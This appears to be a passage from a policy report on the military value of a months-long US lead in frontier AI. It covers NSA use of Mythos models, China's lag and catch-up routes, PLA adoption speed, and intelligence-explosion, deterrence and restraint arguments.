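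The first reading is more convincing about the NSA itself. If its analysts regained access on 26 June, the suspension lasted two weeks, or about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so analysts who still had the older model would have lost little. The suspension would have mattered more if Mythos 5 had made a new kind of operation possible and the NSA had been in the middle of one.

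The second reading is more convincing for the rest of the government, which has to protect far more networks than the NSA can. If foreign hackers soon get models as good as Mythos, the months that CISA and other civilian agencies lost could matter more than anything the NSA gained abroad.

A fast start also doesn't show that the model produced a military or political gain. The NSA was already among the world's most capable hacking organisations, so any gain depends on what Mythos let it do that its own experts could not. Measuring that would require comparing similar operations with and without the model. The agency may have made such a comparison, but it has good reason to keep the results secret.

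The next model could reach the NSA sooner. On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. The order also directs the NSA's director to help run classified tests of the models' cyber capability, as Senator Ted Budd noted in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). The review is voluntary, and testing a model is different from using it in an operation. But if companies take part, the agency could learn what a model can do and prepare to use it before its release.

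## China as a fast follower

If the NSA starts using a new model early, its lead lasts only until a Chinese agency uses an equally capable one. The length of that lead depends on how soon Chinese laboratories match the model and how soon China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), then puts the matching model to use. The first delay is fairly well known because outsiders can test Chinese models, but the evidence on the second consists mostly of purchase requests.

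### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only hacking and two models: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In the simulated company takeover that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

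The range leaves out one poor result. In the simulated takeover, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. A short lag in hacking doesn't imply a short lag in reading satellite images or planning a campaign.

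AISI could not tell whether Chinese models would soon match the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The committee's leaders conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month gap in cyber. But a five-month gap is within AISI's range, and the company that made the comparison competes with Zhipu.

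AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese companies can catch up with earlier American models and still trail the latest ones, because American companies keep improving their models.

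The Chinese models are also cheap to run. At the developers' listed prices, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, on tasks that both solved every time. State subsidies may explain some of the difference, since the House committee says leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support. Even so, a low running cost would help a state with fewer chips give many users access to a model.

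The lag may become harder to measure. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Foreign testers would then need a Chinese company's permission to evaluate them, and published estimates of the lag would cover only the models that China chose to release.

### How the gap closes

Published research is the easiest channel to document, because anyone can read it. Both Chinese and American models build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. American companies now disclose little about how they train their best models, so mostly older ideas spread through papers.

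Open weights let a follower start from a finished model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. American weights can also reach the PLA through a Chinese company. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a PLA laboratory that wanted to use a model called "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025. This was probably the version DeepSeek had built on Llama.

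Chinese developers face many accusations of distillation, mostly from American competitors. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

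The attempts are fairly well documented, but nobody has shown how many months they saved. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it learned nothing from American laboratories, but that estimate covers every channel of learning combined.

Some Chinese military researchers may not need to wait for a Chinese model. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that they have used OpenAI and Anthropic models directly. This would cut the technical lead to almost nothing for any task they are willing to send to an American company, which presumably excludes the most secret ones.

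The evidence on chips is better, since it includes purchase documents. A Reuters investigation found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026). Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. In one, a laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the PLA could not rely on American chips. The requests show that parts of the PLA want these chips, but not how many it obtained.

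An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese access to computing power abroad. Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule, and one source told Reuters the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could slip from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because distillation helps developers refine existing models, while chips matter most for training new ones. He expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the pressure to use Chinese chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable.

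Theft would close the gap fastest, but there is less public evidence of it than of the other methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese firms. Those secrets would help someone build a computing system but not reproduce a model. The "stolen intelligence" that the House committee's leaders write about is distillation. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model, although a successful theft might well stay secret.

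### How fast the PLA adopts AI

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to move technology from companies and universities into the armed forces. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks as the policy's main instruments in AI. These give the PLA an opportunity to use new commercial models, but they don't show how quickly it adopts them.

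Procurement documents suggest that Chinese military units sought to use DeepSeek's models within months of the release of R1 in January 2025. By March, a unit in Anhui Province was asking for a cyber training system that had to work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack", according to McFaul and Bresnick. In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all of the documents, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

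*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Buyers often wanted delivery within three to six months. Adding the two months between R1's release and the Anhui request gives five to eight months from a model's release to a delivered tool.

That is a best case, because a supplier can deliver late and a delivered tool can sit unused, as some American drones did. Most of the requests had small budgets and looked like experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. No public document dates the first use of DeepSeek in a real operation by the PLA, so the PLA's actual adoption lag is unknown. The public record also leaves out classified purchases, which might be faster or slower.

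The PLA buys AI from many firms outside the traditional defence industry. These firms won 764 AI contracts, more than any other type of supplier, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* by Georgetown University's CSET. Two thirds of them were founded after 2010. But CSET also finds that state-owned companies still lead AI procurement overall and that smaller firms face barriers. Only 338 of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract won more than one, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. The PLA is evidently willing to try new suppliers, but most are not yet regular ones.

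PLA researchers disagree about whether DeepSeek is ready for military use, and Cheung and Lau call its adoption "nascent". They report that some researchers want to build it into every part of command and intelligence, and the head of the technology committee at a fighter-design institute says his team already uses it. Experts at the army's artillery academy object that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 sometimes proposes risky tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators found that DeepSeek's response times varied and that tests had used too few samples.

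The Department of War found that in 2024 the PLA was also still working out its doctrine for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI throughout the force. Exercises in 2026 included AI that recognised targets and divided fire among weapons, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, an article from Syria's state news agency, SANA, relays this finding and adds that Chinese researchers complain of too little realistic and varied data for teaching unmanned systems to recognise objects. China last fought a major war in 1979, whereas Maven could draw on data from years of American operations.

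Human weaknesses may slow the PLA more than a shortage of data. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, drew partly on interviews with foreign military operators who had dealt with the PLA. They describe several problems that bear on AI:

- A military commander shares authority with a political commissar, which could cause confusion and slow decisions in combat.
- The services still struggle to fight together, so a model that combines their data would have to cross old boundaries.
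- The PLA could have trouble finding and hitting targets it had not planned for, the job for which American forces use Maven.
- Corruption has produced false training certificates and proficiency reports, which would make it hard to know whether a unit could really use a new tool.

The PLA hopes AI will make up for some of this. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA values software that advises commanders partly because it doubts its officers. But a weak officer is less likely to notice bad advice. Propaganda is a more promising use. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) cites past complaints by Chinese military researchers that the PLA lacks staff who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing content. A chatbot can write such content without new doctrine or changes in how units fight.

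### Whether China spreads technology well

Some analysts think China adopts military AI faster than the United States. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in *Foreign Affairs* that subsidies and tax incentives help Chinese companies adapt civilian products for the PLA, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. They think the PLA is collecting many small gains rather than waiting for a breakthrough. Their argument rests largely on procurement documents, which concern the armed forces directly but show only what they ask for and buy.

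Manufacturing is a separate advantage for China. A consultancy estimates that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment each year, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That should help if AI has to go into thousands of drones, as the Replicator programme showed. It does little for hackers, who need computers and a model.

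Jeffrey Ding, by contrast, argued in 2023 that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it spreads new technology less well than it invents it. In the international innovation rankings he used, China ranked on average more than 30 places lower for spreading technology than for producing it. He also found that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software. He cites the Soviet Union as a warning. It looked like a technological superpower after the Second World War because observers counted its inventions and overlooked how little of its economy used them.

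Ding's evidence comes from the civilian economy and predates the spread of chatbots. It could still matter to the PLA, because a country with fewer engineers who can apply AI has fewer available to its armed forces. But a national weakness need not affect every military use of a technology, as with Russia's submarines before the First World War.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The CSET documents, the better guide on this point, suggest that a PLA unit can often get a new tool quickly. Ding's work gives reason to doubt that such tools will soon spread across a force of about two million people. Neither source supports The Cipher Brief's claim that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow".

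### What the same four months are worth

The table applies the formula for the fielded lead to AISI's shorter estimate of the technical lead, four months. It assumes that American forces need 12 months to adopt a model, the low end of the range for a slow security approval. A fast PLA might need eight months, if suppliers took the full six months to deliver. A slow PLA might need 24 months, the time the Pentagon took to deploy its command-centre programme around the world. The last column instead assumes that the Pentagon meets its 30-day target and uses the model at once.

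| PLA's adoption lag | Fielded lead if the United States needs 12 months | Fielded lead if it needs 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | −3 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 0 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 27 months |

If American adoption lags by 12 months, the United States could lead by 16 months, have no lead, or trail by three months, depending on how fast the PLA adopts AI. Using AISI's longer estimate of seven months for the gap between American and Chinese models would shift each result by only three months in America's favor. Washington therefore has more to gain from learning how fast the PLA adopts AI than from measuring Chinese models more exactly.

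Different parts of the PLA could also fall in different rows. A hacking unit that only has to connect a new model to its existing tools might need five months. A joint headquarters would need new doctrine and the cooperation of services that distrust one another, so it could take more than 24 months. In that case, an American lead in finding software flaws would be short, while a lead in targeting could last for years. If its own forces moved quickly, the United States would then have the longer lead in the slower kind of operation, where it would need it most.

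### China's other options

China can reduce the value of an American capability without matching it. Probasco and colleagues explain that PLA doctrine aims to paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. American forces that reach a model through the cloud depend on those communications. Many of the PLA's AI requests were for tools to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. The Department of War reports that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have infiltrated American critical infrastructure and could disrupt the US military in a conflict.

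Most of these countermeasures work only in a war and would not stop the NSA from quietly reading Chinese files. To prevent that, China needs better network defence. Fixes for the flaws that Mythos found help, since Chinese users of the same software can install them too.

China could also disperse its forces. If AI made it easier to find missile launchers in satellite images, China could move them more often, hide them in tunnels or add decoys. It wouldn't need a new model to do this, but junior commanders in a scattered force have to make more decisions themselves. The PLA's system of commissars discourages that, and recent purges have probably made officers more cautious. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that, in the US-China commission's judgement, the purges have left power over war more concentrated than at any time since Mao.

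Chinese threats could work faster than either. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American drone makers need, and it could threaten to do so again if the United States used an AI advantage against it. A threat to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be far more dangerous. A blockade would cut off new chips but leave existing data centres running, so it would do more to hold back later American models than to end a current lead.

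China's most dangerous response would be to attack before the United States could use its lead. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because it was running out of oil and expected the American navy to outgrow its own, and it lost the war that followed. China's leaders would take a similar gamble only if they believed that an American capability was about to become decisive and that an attack could prevent this. The second belief would be hard to justify, because the United States could keep copies of a model in many places and would still have its nuclear weapons. Some strategists propose sabotaging a rival's AI project as a smaller step.

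China's leaders could still misjudge the danger, because they cannot see what an unreleased American model can do. They might overestimate the model, or mistake a laboratory's delay in releasing it for a secret military programme. Because Xi Jinping holds so much authority, fewer people may be able to correct him. Talking to the United States could help, but the PLA has sometimes refused. According to the Department of War, in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the American secretary of defence and a call from the most senior American officer.

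## The scenario in which AI speeds up its own development

A lead of a few months looks long enough to steal secrets but too short to defeat or coerce a major power. The best argument that it could be decisive assumes that AI systems will do most AI research themselves. If that sped up progress enough, a country only months behind on the calendar could be years behind in capability. Researchers call such rapid acceleration an intelligence explosion, and some expect it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work.

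The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage large enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the state be able to keep its dominance indefinitely. A state that could disarm its rivals in March but not in July would temporarily meet Bostrom's definition. To meet the stricter one, it would have to act before July.

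### From automated research to disarmed rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the argument in a book-length series of essays in June 2024. He was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it, according to the national security publication Lawfare, so he had a financial interest in persuading people.

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI could take over the work of AI researchers. They read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer, so AI could do the same without robots or physical laboratories. Once one system can do the job, a company can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that by about 2027 there would be enough computing power for the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred employed by a leading AI company.

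If AI sped up its own development, a lead of a few months would become a large gap in capability. Better algorithms had been making AI roughly three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a gain of roughly 100,000-fold over ten years. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less. He considers this conservative because it assumes that a million times more research effort speeds up progress only tenfold.

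In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which the leader uses its AI to develop weapons and makes a century of military progress in less than a decade. Better sensors find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones sabotage them, and missile defences stop any missiles the rival still fires. For most of this, he assumes a lead of one to three years. He is less sure about a lead of months, which he says could "plausibly" be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The first superintelligent systems might then be able to shut down an older military by hacking it, before the leader had built any new weapons.

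*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds similar reasoning in several writers and calls it the "dominance doctrine". The leader could use its advantage to stop every other country's AI programme by force, which would make the lead permanent. Aschenbrenner would prefer a deal, offered once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. The Soviet Union rejected a comparable offer, the Baruch Plan, in 1946.

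Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison, the Gulf War of 1991, is much better evidence for the value of a lead of years than of a lead of months. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If AI made military progress ten times faster, a country would need a lead of two to three years to be that far ahead. For a four-month lead to equal a 20-year one, progress would have to be 60 times faster. The coalition also spent more than five months moving its forces into place before it attacked, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

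The case that a lead of months would be enough therefore depends mostly on hacking, which needs no factories. But an army can repair its computers or fight without some of them. The leading state would have to follow a successful cyber attack with physical force, or win a surrender before the victim recovered.

### Whether research would speed up that much

Aschenbrenner thinks computing power is the most important obstacle, because 100 million automated researchers would have to run their experiments on the same machines as the few hundred people they replaced. But he argues that they would waste far less computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers could also test many ideas on small models first.

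He says that perhaps the most compelling version of the objection comes from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to the best models, so adding researchers may not help much. One likely reason is that academics lack the laboratories' computing power. If so, a shortage of computing power would also hold back automated researchers, though they would have access to a laboratory's machines and unpublished results.

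The work that AI cannot yet do could also slow progress. If AI automates 70 percent of a researcher's job, people still have to do the other 30 percent, and their pace limits the whole project. Aschenbrenner expects this to delay the intelligence explosion by only a couple of years, with a tenfold acceleration by 2028.

Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress keeps accelerating. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, even though the researchers keep getting faster. Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favours acceleration, at least for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the question as open in *Against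 racing to AGI* (2025).

The tenfold acceleration has not happened yet. Anthropic found in September 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress for a sustained period. Even a doubling would make a four-month lead worth only eight months of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still be right, because his date for the tenfold acceleration is more than a year away and he expects partial automation to have only a small effect.

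### A gradual version of the argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that a lead could also become decisive without a sudden jump. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

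Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to 30 years. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

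Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks more than one laboratory does, and Britain's rivals had decades to copy it. Even with spies inside the American bomb project, the Soviet Union didn't have its own bomb until four years after the United States did.

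In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. Its lead in time therefore shrinks unless it produces most of its own progress. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for example if one company did 30 percent of the important research.

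### What a four-month lead would be worth

If an AI makes the leader's research ten times faster and the rival is four months from building the same AI, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress in that time. Kokotajlo's correction implies that how much of this lead it keeps depends on how much the rival can learn from the leader. The table applies his reasoning to this example, assuming that the rival also works about ten times faster by the end of the four months.

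| What the rival gets during the four months | Gap at the end, in ordinary progress | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 months | 4 months |
| The 90 percent of new ideas that are public | At most 8 months | At most 24 days |
| A copy of the leader's AI on the first day | 4 months | 12 days |

In the middle row, 36 of the 40 months of progress come from ideas that both sides can use, so the leader adds only four months to its initial four-month lead. Secrecy could therefore matter more than speed. With the same acceleration, a four-month lead grows to 40 months if the leader is secretive but shrinks to 12 days if its AI is stolen at the start.

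The 40 months also measure progress in AI research. Military research might speed up much less, since it needs physical experiments.

### Which delays AI could shorten

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes how scientific progress could outpace military procurement. In its scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so by 2040 the field would have made advances that would otherwise have taken a century. The US Navy is buying 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and they must stay hidden for decades. Before the last one was first deployed, submarine detection would be 50 years ahead of where the Navy would otherwise have expected it to be when that submarine retired.

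Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting when or whether it will happen. They note that AI's effect on science has rarely been measured. In their example, the leader would still have to build the new sensors and place them across an ocean, so a scientific discovery could make an old submarine vulnerable in principle long before a navy could find it.

AI could shorten some steps between a discovery and a result much more easily than others:

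| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Software integration | Writing and checking the code that connects a model to other systems | Getting access to secret data and approval to use it |
| Planning | Comparing thousands of possible operations | Commanders understanding a plan well enough to trust it |
| Weapon design | Simulating designs and choosing the best | Building prototypes and finding what the simulation missed |
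| Testing | Generating test cases and analysing the results | Field tests in real weather, at sea or against a thinking opponent |
| Manufacturing | Designing factories and solving production problems | Making machine tools, obtaining materials and training workers |
| Political decisions | Preparing options and legal advice | Leaders and allies agreeing to take the risk |

The steps that AI cannot speed up limit the total gain. Suppose adoption takes 12 months and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. Adoption would then take 6.6 months, and even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce that below six. The leader's forces would start using the model after the rival's laboratory had caught up. For a cyber weapon, AI might speed up nine tenths of the work by the same factor. Adoption would then take 2.3 months, so the leader could start using the weapon almost two months before the rival's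 laboratory had an equal model.

If the rival still needed 12 months to adopt its own version, the fielded lead would be almost 14 months. But the rival would also have an AI that could speed up adoption. If adoption also took the rival 2.3 months, the fielded lead would again be only four months.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to eventually remove the delay in manufacturing. Robot factories could build more robot factories, and the leader could produce billions of drones. This could be the most powerful part of his scenario, but it would be among the slowest to begin, because people would have to build the first robots in existing factories. The American drone programmes show how long this can take when money, batteries and rare earths are scarce.

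People may also refuse to act as fast as the AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. A president could order officers to trust an AI's plan, but officers who could not check it would have good reason to hesitate before using it against a nuclear power.

### Nuclear weapons that survive

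To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader has to find and destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. China has about 600 warheads. If the leader destroyed or intercepted 99 percent of them, six would remain, enough to destroy several American cities. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against Iran in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 incoming weapons. But more than half of those weapons were slow drones, and the few that got through carried ordinary explosives.

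For this reason, Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. The leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, and several difficult technical conditions would have to hold at the same time. It would have to find submarines at sea, launchers on the move and weapons in tunnels. It could test each method separately but could not rehearse the whole attack on the real target.

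An attacker who hacks the command system instead of trying to find every weapon cannot be sure of preventing retaliation, because countries prepare for losing contact with their forces. British missile submarines, for example, carry handwritten orders from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the government. In some countries, cutting communications might itself trigger retaliation.

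Aschenbrenner replies that a superintelligence could find methods that nobody has thought of. Past experience with weapons cannot rule this out. But a leading state considering an attack would have to trust an unfamiliar method completely on its first use, within months of inventing it.

AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that merely believed its rival could find its nuclear weapons might put them on high alert and treat ambiguous signals as an attack. It might also build more missiles or move them more often, which would make them harder to destroy. The United States would also have reason to worry about better undersea sensing, since it keeps more of its deployed warheads on submarines than on land-based missiles or bombers.

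### Whether the leader could stay far enough ahead

A short lead might not grow large enough to be decisive, even if a very large lead would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over a rival at level 29. To keep a decisive advantage, the leader would have to stay many levels ahead while new systems kept bringing the rival closer.

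Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that an intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels before the rival started, but they point out that it would also make it harder for people to keep control of the AI. A country would not gain an advantage from the most powerful system if nobody controlled it.

Theft is a more immediate problem. A widely used scale rates the security of AI models from one to five, and a company at level five can withstand a determined attack by a leading state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and they doubt that quick fixes could raise the companies to four or five within months. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an automated researcher, launch its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less careful. He wants laboratories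 to secure their secrets first, though tighter security would also slow their researchers.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed. His main evidence is that the performance difference between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Like China Daily's similar figure, these percentages cannot be converted into months, and later estimates still put the gap at about half a year.

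Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" and keep their best work to themselves as progress accelerated. If they did, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, and the rapid copying of recent years would be a weaker guide to the future. Abiri's evidence is therefore persuasive about ordinary competition between companies but less so about a secret intelligence explosion.

### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

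A rival that expected to lose everything could act before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. A state would start with covert sabotage, then use open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If the threat worked, no state would dare to try for a decisive advantage.

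Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay a project but not stop progress for good. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, and eventually researchers would need fewer large data centres. They also see several ways for the threat to fail:

- A well-protected project might be able to resist hacking and sabotage, leaving missiles as the only option.
- A state might bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the project.
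- Deterrence works only if both governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous, and that the other would really attack.

Other critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, have explained why such a system might be unstable. The system depends on knowing how close a rival is, and the United States misjudged how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. An intelligence explosion would be even harder to watch, since it might happen inside a few buildings over a few months. Pruet and colleagues warn that major discoveries in a data centre could be almost invisible from outside.

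The weaker side's incentive to attack depends on how AI progresses. If AI's benefits come gradually, Pruet and colleagues write, the weaker side has little reason to start a war. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the weaker side has a strong reason to attack before that happens. This makes a lead of months harder to exploit, because the more convincing China's leaders find Aschenbrenner's argument, the more likely they are to act before the lead pays off.

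Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why countries race anyway. In the usual argument for racing, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and they lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

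If the rival races, racing still scores 1 rather than 0. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, so the result mainly shows how much depends on what each country expects the other to do.

### Who could order an attack

In the United States, the president would probably make the decision. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered attacks without its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to inform Congress within 48 hours and, in general, to end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. A strike meant to disarm a rival in hours would be over before the 60-day limit applied.

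The president could therefore give the order quickly, but would need to know that the capability existed. A company's researchers would probably see the first signs of an intelligence explosion, perhaps months before they told the government. Officials would then have to decide whether the model could disarm a nuclear power, and most of the people able to judge that would work for the company that built it.

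A state-run AI project could shorten this delay, because the government would see new capabilities as they appeared and could connect them to military systems early. It could also keep them secret. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become America's most important national defence project, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

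Starting such a project late could waste the lead it was supposed to protect. The original Manhattan Project took almost three years to reach its first bomb test. This time the government could build on existing work, but it would have to combine companies with different computers, software and staff. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power in an emergency. If that took six months, a four-month lead would be gone before the project was running.

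A state-run project would also alarm rivals. They could reasonably assume that a government building superintelligence in secret wanted to use it against them, and a single project would give them an obvious target to spy on or attack.

### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce the danger of a preventive attack by committing in advance not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to. Under this policy, which they call restraint, the United States could still defend itself, compete in other ways, and keep building advanced AI. They argue that governments should consider restraint alongside deterrence and racing, but do not claim that it is the best option.

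A promise alone would not be enough, because an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would be hard or impossible to break. A president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty and would suffer politically for going back on it. Engineers could write respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. The government could also change who has to approve the use of a powerful model, or put new limits on the president's war powers.

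Such commitments are hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks large today might look small to a country that could dominate the world. Losing the trust of allies matters less to a government that no longer needs them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Second, intentions change, so Chinese leaders might believe the current president and still fear the next one, or expect any president to become more aggressive once victory seemed easy.

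Restraint becomes more practical if rivals are uncertain. China's leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy their country. In that case the United States would only have to make them somewhat more confident that waiting was safer than war.

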